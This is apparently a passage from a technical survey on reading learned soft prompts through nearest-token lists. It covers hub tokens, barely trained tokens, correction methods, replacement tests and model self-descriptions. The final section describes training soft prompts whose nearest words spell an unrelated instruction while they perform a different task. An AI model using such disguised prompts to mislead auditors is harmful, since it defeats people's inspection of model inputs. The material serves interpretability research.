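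A token that can come first may still rarely do so. The post on random directions drew three million random vectors and recorded which token of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had the highest dot product with each. If all tokens were equally likely, each would have come first about 60 times. The most frequent one came first 1,760 times, and 510 of the 50,257 tokens never did. In a control run with random embeddings, every token came first between 16 and 146 times, so GPT-J's uneven counts reflect the arrangement of its embeddings.

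The tokens that came first most often included "gif", "kids" and accented capital vowels. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and common punctuation marks, 72 never came first. Someone who finds "kids" when reading a GPT-J soft prompt by dot product should first check how often random vectors give the same result. The experiment provides only a baseline, because trained vectors don't point in random directions, and the frequencies for them could be quite different.

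### Hubs

A few tokens can be near neighbours of a great many vectors even if length plays no part. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied this in data of many kinds, using a count called the k-occurrence. For nearest-word lists, take a collection $Q$ of $n$ vectors and find the $k$ nearest tokens to each. The k-occurrence of a token $w$ is then

$$N_k(w) = \#\{\, q \in Q : w \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest tokens to } q \,\}.$$

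If the $k$ nearest tokens are listed for each of $n$ vectors, the average number of lists per token is always $kn/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With 10,000 vectors, five neighbours each and CLIP's 49,152 tokens, this is about 1, so a token that appeared in 500 lists would be a clear hub.

The reason for hubs lies in how distances behave in spaces with many dimensions. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate it with random points. In three dimensions, the distances between points vary a lot in relation to their average. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none of 10,000 is below 20. With the distances so similar, a small advantage can decide which point is nearest, and points near the centre have such an advantage. If the vectors $q$ have mean $\mu$, the average squared distance from a token's embedding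 $e$ to them is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - e \rVert^2 = \lVert e - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - \mu \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so a token closer to the mean is closer to the vectors on average, even if it is not especially close to any of them.

Radovanović and colleagues measured the effect in sets of 10,000 random points, using the skewness of the k-occurrence counts. Skewness is zero when the counts are symmetric around their average and large when a few points have very high counts. For uniformly distributed points and Euclidean distance, skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For normally distributed points, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions. In 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62), though less steeply than in the random data.

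Cosine similarity produced hubs in the uniform data but not in the normal data. The uniform points had coordinates between 0 and 1, so they all lay to one side of the origin, whereas the normal points surrounded it. Off-centre data is therefore a likely source of hubs in cosine readings, and vocabulary embeddings are often off-centre.

Stop words are hubs in at least one kind of comparison in language models. Nielsen and colleagues took 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and listed the ten most probable next tokens after each passage in five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In all five, the main hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. Every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists.

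These hubs are sensible guesses because common words often come next. On one text collection, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. But next-token prediction compares a model's final state with its output embeddings, whereas a nearest-word list compares an input vector with the input embeddings. Stop words may not be hubs in that second comparison. Nielsen and colleagues did find misleading hubs when they compared output embeddings with each other, and they expect input embeddings to behave similarly.

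Hubs are one possible explanation for words that recur across unrelated tasks, such as "learn" in the lists from Li and colleagues. If "learn" is a hub, it should also appear near random vectors with the same lengths and mean as the learned ones. If it comes from shared starting values, it should already be near the vectors before training. If neither is true, training probably moved the vectors towards it. Hub measurements on ordinary embeddings and model states can't distinguish these cases, because they involve no soft prompts.

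### A shared direction and barely trained tokens

Vocabulary embeddings do not spread evenly around the origin. The post *Mapping the semantic void* describes GPT-J's embeddings as lying where two spherical shells intersect, around a centre other than the origin. An earlier post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reached a compatible result by accident while looking for the token nearest to the centre of each cluster of a model's embeddings. The same few strange strings kept appearing, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", usually without belonging to the cluster in question. Many of them were among the closest embeddings to the average of the whole vocabulary, but they were not the shortest.

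Finding the word nearest a cluster centre is closer to reading a soft prompt than most of the other evidence is, because a cluster centre, like a learned vector, need not match any token. The word nearest the centre of a group of ordinary, related words can therefore be an odd token. However, cluster centres are averages, which tend to lie near the middle of the vocabulary, where a trained soft prompt vector may never be.

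In their follow-up, Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compared three models and found that different kinds of token lie near the centre.

| Model | Examples nearest the average embedding | Distance of the nearest | Typical distance | Examples farthest away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | "externalToEVA", "quickShip", control characters | 1.53 | 3.39 | "SPONSORED", "soDeliveryDate" |
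| GPT-2 XL | "'re", "It", "That", "There" | 1.10 | 1.84 | "rawdownload", "RandomRedditor" |
| GPT-J | "attRot", "EStreamFrame", "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.06 | 1.00 | "gif", "kids" |

The same kind of vector could therefore have stop words as its neighbours in GPT-2 XL and odd, glitch-like strings in GPT-J, although both models use the same vocabulary. The two kinds of neighbour may have the same cause.

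Rumbelow and Watkins also noticed that, by cosine, the odd tokens seemed closer to almost every token than anything else was. A shared direction would produce this. Write each embedding as the average embedding plus a remainder, $e_w = \mu + r_w$, and suppose that the remainders are perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other. If $\mu$ and the remainders all have the same length, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of

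$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2} = 0.5.$$

A token with almost no remainder has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with every ordinary token, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

Many of these odd tokens hardly occurred in training. The tokenizer and the model often learn from different text, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token but almost absent from the data that trains the embeddings. To find such tokens, Land and Bartolo first ranked the vocabulary by embedding length, or by closeness to the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused. They then asked the model to repeat each of the top 2%, and counted a token as barely trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

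Confirmed barely trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, but the share varied: 20 of 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B, and 2,450 of 151,646 in Qwen1.5 32B. At these rates, such tokens would seldom appear in a short list by chance, and would appear often only if they were also hubs.

Where the barely trained tokens end up depends on whether the model uses one matrix for both input and output. If it does, each training step pushes the embedding of every token except the correct one away from the model's current output state. Tokens that never occur receive almost the same pushes, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. This may have happened in GPT-2 XL, where the 20 tokens farthest from the average embedding, many of them strings of this kind, are all between 3.32 and 3.34 away from it. If the matrices are separate,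 the input embeddings of barely trained tokens can instead stay near their starting values or shrink towards the origin.

A soft prompt vector initialized from a word's embedding contains the shared direction $\mu$, so tokens near the average embedding should rank high by cosine. If the vector is initialized with small random numbers instead, it contains little of $\mu$, and those tokens have no particular advantage unless training adds $\mu$. Comparing the nearest-token lists from both initializations on the same model would test this explanation.

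One result suggests that the effect does not always hide a relevant word. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* set its starting values by averaging several words' embeddings, which keeps the direction they share and weakens what is particular to each word. This should favour tokens near the centre, yet the French vector still ended up nearest to "French".

### What the usual repairs change

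Subtracting the average embedding from the soft prompt vector and from every token's embedding removes the shared direction. This changes the ranking by cosine and by dot product, but it doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because $(p - \mu) - (e_w - \mu) = p - e_w$. It would therefore not change any of the words in CoOp's table, which uses Euclidean distance. Subtracting the average from the token embeddings alone doesn't change a dot-product ranking either, because every score shifts by the same amount, $p \cdot \mu$.

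Subtracting the average $\mu$ can distort the list of nearest words for a vector that started from random numbers. If $p$ contains none of the shared direction, $p - \mu$ points partly in the opposite direction, and the new list will favour tokens that lie that way. It is safer to measure how much of $\mu$ the vector contains before deciding whether to subtract it. Subtraction also leaves barely trained tokens near the average with tiny remainders that may be mostly noise, and rescaling for a cosine comparison makes these count as much as any other token.

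Scaling every embedding to the same length makes the dot-product and Euclidean rankings match the cosine ranking. It removes the effects of frequency that act through length, and each token then ranks first for its own embedding, unless another token points in exactly the same direction. But scaling doesn't remove the shared direction, so hubs can remain. In Radovanović and colleagues' random data, cosine was free of hubs only when the points surrounded the origin, which suggests subtracting the average embedding before rescaling.

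Other methods correct for hubs directly. Nielsen and colleagues list eleven, one of which is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. Lample and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for matching words between languages. Applied to a soft prompt vector $p$ and a token $w$, the formula is

$$\text{CSLS}(p, w) = 2\cos(p, e_w) - r_E(p) - r_Q(w).$$

Here $r_E(p)$ is the average cosine between $p$ and its $K$ nearest embeddings, and $r_Q(w)$ is the average cosine between $e_w$ and its $K$ nearest vectors in a reference collection $Q$. For a single soft prompt vector, $r_E(p)$ is the same for all tokens, so only $r_Q(w)$ can change their order. This term is large for hubs because they are close to many vectors in $Q$.

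Suppose "the" has a cosine of 0.30 with a soft prompt vector, and "paw" has 0.25. Ranking by cosine alone puts "the" first. Now suppose "the" has an average cosine of 0.28 with its nearest reference vectors, and "paw" has an average of 0.12. Leaving out the shared term, the corrected scores are $0.60 - 0.28 = 0.32$ for "the" and $0.50 - 0.12 = 0.38$ for "paw", so "paw" now ranks first.

The CSLS result depends on the reference collection, and one soft prompt of 16 vectors is too small to serve as one. Random vectors would reveal tokens that are close to everything because of the geometry. Soft prompts from many other tasks would also reveal words that training favours regardless of the task, but using them can remove real information. If dozens of classification tasks share the answer labels "yes" and "no", CSLS would penalise those labels even in a soft prompt that stores them. Nielsen and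 colleagues similarly advise against removing hubs in next-token prediction, because the hubs are useful guesses.

Filtering removes stop words, fragments or symbols from the list and replaces them with the next tokens in the ranking. The remaining tokens keep their distances and their order.

| Repair | Euclidean ranking | Cosine ranking | Dot-product ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average from both sides | unchanged | changes | changes |
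| Scale embeddings to equal length | becomes the cosine ranking | unchanged | becomes the cosine ranking |
| CSLS | not used | lowers hubs | not used |
| Filter tokens | same order, with gaps | same order, with gaps | same order, with gaps |

Subtracting the average and rescaling change the vectors before they are compared. CSLS leaves the vectors unchanged but scores each token differently, and filtering only changes which tokens are displayed. The frozen model receives the original soft prompt in every case, so a more readable list is not necessarily more faithful. The replacement test can show whether the plain list or the repaired one keeps more of the soft prompt's effect.

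Filtering is easiest to defend when it follows a rule fixed in advance, such as removing the tokens that Land and Bartolo's method identifies as barely trained. Filtering out stop words can remove relevant words, since "not" is on many stop-word lists but could matter a great deal in a prompt. A fair presentation would give each word's original rank and distance, so readers can see whether "paw" was the nearest token or the fortieth.

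Filtering also makes chance matches more likely. If a fifth of the vocabulary is fragments that nobody would accept as relevant, removing them raises the share of relevant tokens from 2% to 2.5%, and the probability of at least one chance match in a list of 16 words from 28% to 33%.

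## Whether the nearest word tracks what training changed

A learned vector's nearest word can simply be the word it started from. Lester and colleagues noticed in 2021 that answer labels used as starting words often stayed among the neighbours. Two studies from 2026 allow a closer look, one by comparing vectors before and after training, the other by putting the nearest words into the model in place of the soft prompt. (CoOp's vectors started from random numbers, so its lists are free of this problem.)

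### Starting words that survive training

Zhang and colleagues examined soft prompts for six language models, using only the weights. In each model, 84–100% of the vectors still had their starting word as their nearest word. Yet in five of the six, the vectors had moved a long way, with a median cosine similarity to the starting word of 0.25 to 0.34. That is an angle of 70 to 76 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. At these angles, the starting word's direction accounts for only 6–12% of a vector's squared length.

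The sixth model, GPT-OSS, behaved differently. Its vectors kept a cosine of 0.999 with their starting words, an angle of about 2.6 degrees. The researchers don't explain this, but one possible reason is that its vectors are longer. The AdamW optimiser moves each coordinate by an amount that depends little on the coordinate's size, so the same number of steps turns a long vector less than a short one. The researchers don't report the vectors' lengths, so this is a guess.

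The nearest-word lists for the six models would therefore look much alike, each consisting mostly of the words the vectors started from. Yet the vectors hardly turned in one model and turned most of the way to a right angle in the other five.

Training pushed many of the vectors in related directions, which the nearest words don't show. Zhang and colleagues computed the effective rank of the changes, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. It was between 44 and 157 out of a possible 256, lower than in shuffled or random controls.

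### Why a starting word is hard to displace

This persistence looks less strange once we know how close a word has to be to come first. Take a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Its cosine with any one embedding is usually tiny, around $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the probability that it exceeds some value $c$ is at most about $e^{-dc^2/2}$. Among $V$ tokens, we should therefore expect about $V e^{-dc^2/2}$ to exceed $c$. Setting this number to one gives the approximate cosine of the best match:

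$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.076. This is a slight overestimate, and a more precise calculation gives 0.070. (The 0.065 used earlier for T5, which has a smaller vocabulary, came from the more precise calculation.) Doubling the vocabulary would raise the formula's result only from 0.076 to 0.078. The number of dimensions matters more. For CLIP, with 512 dimensions and 49,152 tokens, the formula gives 0.21.

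Now let a vector start at the embedding $e$ and let training add a change $\Delta$ at right angles to it. If $r$ is the length of the change divided by the length of $e$, the cosine between the trained vector and its starting word is

$$\cos(e + \Delta,\, e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}.$$

| Length of the change, relative to the starting embedding | Cosine with the starting word | Starting word's share of the squared length |
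|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.999 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3.2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 12.5 | 0.08 | 0.6% |

At a cosine of 0.3, typical of the five models, training has added a change more than three times as long as the original embedding. The starting word is still the nearest by a wide margin, because the closest unrelated word would have a cosine of only about 0.08 by chance. The change would have to be about twelve times as long as the original embedding before an unrelated word became the nearest. In a space as narrow as CLIP's, a change less than five times as long would be enough.

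This idealised calculation assumes that the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions and that the change is unrelated to any of them. Real embeddings share a common direction and include hubs, so an unrelated token can have a cosine above 0.08, especially if training adds some of the common direction to the vector. But an unrelated token would need about four times the chance value to overtake a cosine of 0.3, and the high persistence rates suggest that few do.

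It is more worrying that the list can miss a change that does point towards a relevant word. If training moves a vector by 3.2 times the length of its starting embedding, partly towards the word "verify", then "verify" becomes the nearest word only if that part of the movement is longer than the starting embedding. Up to 31% of the movement's length could therefore lie in the direction of "verify", roughly four times what chance would give, and the list would still show the starting word first. A list of five words might not help either, because other forms of the starting word could fill the remaining places.

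One can instead look up the words nearest to the change, $p - e$, rather than to the trained vector $p$. In the "verify" example, this would remove the starting word and leave "verify" as the nearest word by a wide margin. This method requires the starting values, which anyone who runs the training can record. Zhang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the changes but didn't list the words nearest to them. If the changes have no clear neighbours either, that would be much stronger evidence against a hidden meaning in words than the persistence of the starting words.

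Some published neighbours are no closer than chance. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* gives the top tokens for a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. They are "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", all with cosines of around 0.09. With 150,000 tokens, the formula gives a chance cosine of 0.08 for vectors of width 4,096 and 0.11 for vectors of width 2,048. A cosine of 0.09 is thus about what a vector pointing at no particular word would produce, so this vector has no informative nearest word. Printing the cosine beside each word, along with the chance value for that model, would make such cases easy to recognise.

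### A mathematics soft prompt whose words stayed the same

Zhang and colleagues tested the behaviour of one soft prompt in detail, the mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS. The student is the model before reinforcement learning, and the teacher is the same model after it. The teacher, the student, and the student with the soft prompt each answered 100 held-out competition and textbook-style questions twice, which produced 600 answers. The researchers then ran the models on the same answers and compared each model's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at every position.

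They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Write $D(T \,\|\, A)$ for the average divergence from the teacher $T$ to a model $A$, and let $S$ be the student without a soft prompt. The share of the gap that $A$ closes is

$$G(A) = 100\left(1 - \frac{D(T \,\|\, A)}{D(T \,\|\, S)}\right).$$

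The unaided student scores 0, and a model whose predictions always match the teacher's scores 100. On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt reduced the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It did about as well on the student's answers (86.5%), so the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

The starting vectors closed only 2% of the gap. Because the cosine is 0.999, practically every trained vector's nearest word is still its starting word, so replacing the vectors with their nearest words would restore the prompt as it was before training. The 2% result is therefore in effect a replacement test, though the researchers don't present it as one, and it means the nearest words keep about 2% of the soft prompt's effect.

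The result is striking because the vectors are so close to their nearest words. At an angle of 2.6 degrees, each vector has moved sideways by only about 4.5% of its length, though its length may also have changed. Patel and colleagues suggest that the space of soft prompts may be "highly jagged", with behaviour changing sharply between token embeddings, and this soft prompt is consistent with that. Whatever the reason, 256 small displacements changed the output a great deal, and the nearest words were not good descriptions even though they were close.

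The researchers inferred what the soft prompt does from the student model's output. The soft prompt made the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and a question mark, and less likely to write "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. Without the soft prompt, the student tended to state a result and move on, while with it the student first questioned the result, as the teacher does.

They then tried to get the same effect with text, placed where the soft prompt had been.

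| Inserted in place of the soft prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer version that adds a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |

Raising the model's reasoning effort setting from medium to high closed none of the gap. The neutral instruction closed about half as much of the gap as the best one, so the request to check results added only about one percentage point.

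Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". This goes further than their evidence, because they tried only three handwritten instructions, and an automatic search over wordings might have found a much better one. They have shown only that a correct short description of the behaviour doesn't reproduce it.

They also traced how the soft prompt reaches the output. A transformer processes text by attention, in which each position collects information from earlier positions. The tokens of the answer can attend to the soft prompt directly. Or the tokens of the question can attend to it, and the answer can then pick up its influence from them. The researchers blocked these routes in turn and calculated how much of the improvement remained:

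$$K(A) = 100 \cdot \frac{D(T \,\|\, S) - D(T \,\|\, A)}{D(T \,\|\, S) - D(T \,\|\, S{+}P)},$$

where $S{+}P$ is the student with the full soft prompt and $A$ is the same model with some attention blocked. When only the answer's tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of the improvement remained. When only the input's tokens could, 33% remained, and with both routes blocked, about 1%. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly do the same work.

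Different tokens in the answer also received different information from the soft prompt. When the researchers gave every answer token the same average of the information it would have received at one early layer, the share fell from 80% to 28%. A nearest-word list treats each vector as one fixed item, but here a vector's contribution depended on which token was attending to it. The masking result suggests that a complete account would have to include how the model attends to the vectors. It doesn't prove that the soft prompt has no verbal equivalent, because the words of an ordinary instruction can also contribute differently to different tokens.

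All these behavioural results come from a single soft prompt, in the model whose vectors hardly turned, and they have no confidence intervals. In the other five models, training turned the median vector by at least 70 degrees and the soft prompts recovered at least 88% of the teacher's gain in task scores, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the starting vectors alone performed there. Randomly chosen words probably wouldn't do well, but the test would be very easy to run.

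### Nearest words in place of a detection prompt

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* states in its main text that replacing each vector with its nearest text token or image patch "retains most of the adaptation", which seems at first to show the opposite. The detailed results in its appendix are much less favourable.

The researchers ran the replacement test on Qwen3-VL-8B and chose each vector's nearest token by cosine similarity. They used nine datasets, but on one, of dental images, every version scored zero. These are the other eight:

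| Dataset | No prompt | Soft prompt | Nearest words | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports from above | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 36% |
| Sports actions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | none |
| Document elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 13% |
| Industrial defects | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 29% |
| FLIR camera images | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 27% |
| Lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 35% |
| Defects in wood | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 55% |
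| "wb-prova" (plants and animals) | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | none |

On sports actions and "wb-prova", the nearest words did worse than no prompt. Across the other six datasets, they kept about 33% of the soft prompt's gain, the figure given in the appendix. Across all eight, they kept 24%.

"Most" is accurate only for the raw scores. The nearest words average 9.9, which is 76% of the soft prompt's 13.1, but the model reaches 8.9, or 68%, with no prompt.

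### Why inserting spaces could help

Even 24% is puzzling. The vectors in this study started from the space character, and the researchers report that the space is usually still the closest token after training. For most soft prompts, then, the replacement test must have inserted one to three spaces between the image and the question. The researchers also write that, with these starting values, the model initially behaves exactly as it does without a prompt. If that were so, inserting spaces should keep none of the gain.

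A space with no meaning can probably still affect the computation. Each inserted token gives the model an extra position where it can gather information from the image before processing the question, and shifts the question to a later position. The input also differs slightly from the format the model was trained on. Any of these changes could raise or lower a detection score. The score rose from 14.2 to 17.6 on lacrosse and fell from 27.6 to 25.1 on "wb-prova".

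Some alternative explanations are weaker. Random variation in the model's output is too small to explain the result, because repeated evaluations of the same soft prompt differed by at most about half a point. The soft prompts for airports and document elements came after the question and before the image, so this order may have contributed to their results. But the nearest words still kept part of the gain on four datasets with the usual order. The researchers don't list the tokens they inserted for each dataset, so some vectors may also have had a more useful nearest word than the space.

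One control would mostly settle the matter: insert the same number of untrained spaces in the same place and measure the score. The study doesn't report it. If the spaces alone scored 17.6 on lacrosse, the nearest words would have preserved nothing that training added. In general, the replacement test needs a better zero point than the model with no prompt:

$$\frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{soft}} - A_{\text{control}}},$$

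where $A_{\text{control}}$ is the score with text that can't contain anything learned, such as the starting words. When the nearest words are the starting words, this share is zero by construction, as it should be. For the mathematics soft prompt, the choice of zero point hardly matters, since the starting words closed just 2% of the gap. For the detection prompts, it could remove the whole effect.

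These shares also depend on the soft prompt's own score, which is uncertain. The team trained each soft prompt three times with different random seeds. The lacrosse prompt scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2, and the last two scores are below the 14.2 that the model reaches without any prompt. The replacement test used the 24.1 run. With either of the other runs, the soft prompt would have had no gain to keep, and the nearest words would have beaten it.

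Averaging over seeds changes the overall comparison too. On the six datasets where the soft prompt came between the image and the question, the model averages 10.8 without a prompt. The selected soft prompts average 15.4, but all three seeds together average 12.0. The nearest words of the selected soft prompts average 11.9. So 24% or 33% is a poor estimate of how much of a typical soft prompt its nearest words preserve. The similar averages don't mean that spaces do what the soft prompts do, since the soft prompts help on some datasets and hurt on others.

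### Image patches as neighbours

The same study also searched image patches, and the nearest ones showed the target object only when the question didn't name it. But in both settings, the nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting ones.

The soft prompts had learned different things, and the difference showed in their nearest patches but not in their nearest words. The space character would have had an advantage over other words because it was the starting value. As calculated above, a vector can move considerably in the direction of "aeroplane", for example, and still have the space as its nearest word. No patch had this advantage over the others, since none was a starting value. The researchers suggest instead that the model represents a missing object more naturally in visual terms than in words. Looking up the words nearest to the change in each vector would help to separate these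 explanations. The evidence consists of examples, with no count of how often the patches matched the object.

Patches did worse than words as replacements. Their average score was 5.3, below the 8.9 without a prompt, and on three datasets the model produced no readable detections. On the five datasets where it still worked, patches kept 28% of the gain, compared with 35% for words. But the researchers ran this test only with soft prompts trained with the object's name in the question, and the patches nearest to those prompts didn't show the object. Nobody has reported a replacement test for the patches that did show it.

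### Asking the model to describe its soft prompt

If the nearest words miss what training changed, the model may be able to describe it in sentences, called a verbalisation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* first asked the model directly what the learned vectors meant. The model usually treated them as a space, their closest token. When the question was repeated with an image and a question in place, the soft prompt made the model detect objects instead of explaining anything.

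They settled on an indirect procedure:

1. With the soft prompt active, ask the model to describe the objects being detected in each training image.
2. Have the model condense these descriptions into one general instruction.
3. Remove the soft prompt, put the instruction into the ordinary question, and measure accuracy on the test images.

Across 20 datasets, the resulting instructions scored 12.5 on average, compared with 10.8 for the plain question. That matched the best automatic prompt-search method in the comparison. But when the team ran the procedure without the soft prompt, the instructions still scored 12.2, so most of the improvement came from describing the images and summarising the descriptions.

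The soft prompts scored 14.7, although choosing the position of the vectors on the test images somewhat inflates the score. The verbalisation keeps 44% of their gain when measured from the plain question and 12% when measured from the control, and even the 12% is doubtful. The soft prompt improved the instructions on ten datasets, by 1.9 points on average, and made them worse on the other ten, by 1.4. The benefit was largest for aerial images, at 4.1 points, and documents, at 2.6, where the unprompted model was weak. That could be a real pattern, but an average difference of 0.3 can't establish it when training runs vary this much.

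The instructions also didn't carry over well to another model. They averaged 9.3 on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which scores 9.9 with the plain question, so they seem to have made it slightly worse. The original vectors, loaded unchanged, averaged 11.6 and did better than the instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets. (The study elsewhere reports 10.7 for the same transfer and doesn't explain the difference.) The vectors must contain something useful that the instructions leave out.

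In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers knew what each soft prompt should convey. They trained soft prompts of ten vectors for a two-billion-parameter model, which had to add or multiply the numbers in a short list without being told which. For each operation, they trained one soft prompt on one-digit numbers and another on two-digit numbers. The model gave the exact answer on 86–100% of new examples, so the vectors must have conveyed the operation somehow.

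The nearest words didn't show what training had changed. All 40 vectors, ten for each of the four tasks, had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with cosines of about 0.80 to 0.82. These cosines are far above what chance would produce, so even a high cosine doesn't guarantee an informative word. Because it is nearest to every vector, the token is a clear example of a hub. It may be one of the barely trained tokens that lie near the average embedding, although the researchers don't test this or give the vectors' starting values.

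When the researchers asked the model about the vectors alone, it produced fragments in Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. Its answers improved greatly when a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. When they gave it the addition prompt with the numbers 53 and 93 and asked what the task was, it replied with a question about their sum and then answered it correctly. When they gave it the multiplication prompt and asked it to restate the input, it produced an instruction to multiply the two numbers.

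Unlike the musical symbol, these replies name the operation. But they may not be descriptions in the usual sense, since a soft prompt that makes the model add will naturally also make it write about sums. The replies may still be good enough for an auditor if they are reliable, but the study gives examples rather than a success rate. With the one-digit addition prompt, the model solved 96% of the problems but most often described its task as completing a sequence.

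### How far soft prompts lie from words

These failures may occur because soft prompts are too far from the vocabulary for its words to describe them. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, report that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those containing natural language. They warn that directly comparing the two may be misleading, and that uninterpretable inputs could leave deployed models open to manipulation.

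Five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues examined fit this account. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to its nearest word is far from every word, even if the nearest one is the word it started from. GPT-OSS doesn't fit, because its vectors stayed within a few degrees of ordinary tokens and their nearest words were just as useless. A vector far from every word can also have a sensible nearest word. The French vector described earlier was nearest to "French", partly because of its starting value, at a cosine of only about 0.5.

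The distance to the nearest word is a useful warning but can't replace a test of behaviour. A good test would use a soft prompt for which a correct text is known to exist. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a way to make one. The researchers take an ordinary text prompt and the documents a model generates from it, then train vectors to reproduce the same distribution of documents. With more documents, the soft prompt's behaviour converges on that of the original text. Anyone proposing a way to read soft prompts could check whether it recovers the original prompt, or at least its meaning, from these vectors. The vectors should start from unrelated words, so that a correct reading can't be left over from the starting point.

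## Prompts that do one task and read as another

Nobody chose the uninformative words in the lists described so far, such as "London" or a musical symbol. Khashabi and colleagues asked whether they could choose a prompt's nearest words. They trained soft prompts that classified film reviews or news stories while their nearest words spelled out an instruction for a different task or a line of computer code, and accuracy hardly fell. They call this mismatch between a prompt's task and its nearest words waywardness.

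### The hypothesis

Training from different random starting values gives different soft prompts for the same task. If a great many soft prompts solve a task about equally well, then for any given text, some of them may lie next to it.

To state this precisely, let $\ell(P; D)$ be the average loss of soft prompt $P$ on dataset $D$, and let $P^\star$ be the best soft prompt of length $L$ that training finds without restrictions. Let $\text{proj}(P)$ be the sequence of nearest words. The hypothesis is that for every length $L$, model and dataset there is a small $\Delta$ such that, for any text $w$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde P$ satisfies

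$$\big|\ell(\tilde P; D_{\text{test}}) - \ell(P^\star; D_{\text{test}})\big| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{proj}(\tilde P) = w.$$

The same $\Delta$ has to cover every text, including a description of the opposite task. But the hypothesis sets no upper limit on $\Delta$. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so some $\Delta$ will always be large enough, and only its size in experiments is of interest.

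### How to build such a prompt

The method is ordinary prompt tuning with one extra term:

1. Choose a target text $w$ of $L$ tokens.
2. Set the $L$ vectors to the embeddings of those tokens.
3. Train the vectors to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for moving away from the text:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P; D) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert p_l - e_{w_l} \rVert^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary training. With a very large $\gamma$, the vectors stay on the words and the result is a text prompt, which does the task badly. The team found that $\gamma = 0.01$ gave a reasonable balance for all their datasets and texts. This pull is gentle, since if every vector sits at distance 1 from its word, the penalty adds 0.01 to the loss, about as much as lowering the probability of each correct answer by 1% of its value.

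They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and five classification datasets. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these datasets. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks, from the Natural-Instructions collection, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each text and dataset, they trained soft prompts with three random seeds, along with unrestricted soft prompts of the same length and from the same starting values.

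The study compared the nearest words with the target using the F1 score, which combines the share of the nearest words that occur in the target with the share of the target's words that occur among the nearest words. The score ignores punctuation, articles and inflections. If one word out of $n$ is wrong, the score is $1 - 1/n$, or about 93% for a text of 14 words.

### What the soft prompts scored and how they read

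| Dataset | Classes | Unrestricted accuracy | Accuracy with chosen text | Relative drop | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, good or bad) | 2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 2 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC (kind of answer a question needs) | 6 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3% | 86.1% |

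On four of the datasets, the nearest words matched at least 94% of the target and accuracy fell by 2% or less. TREC had a lower overlap and a larger drop in accuracy, which the team attributes to the difficulty of learning good soft prompts for it. An overlap of 86% means about two wrong words in 14.

The relative drop is still small after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, which is about 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AGNews. The chosen text reduces the soft prompt's gain over guessing by at most about 3%.

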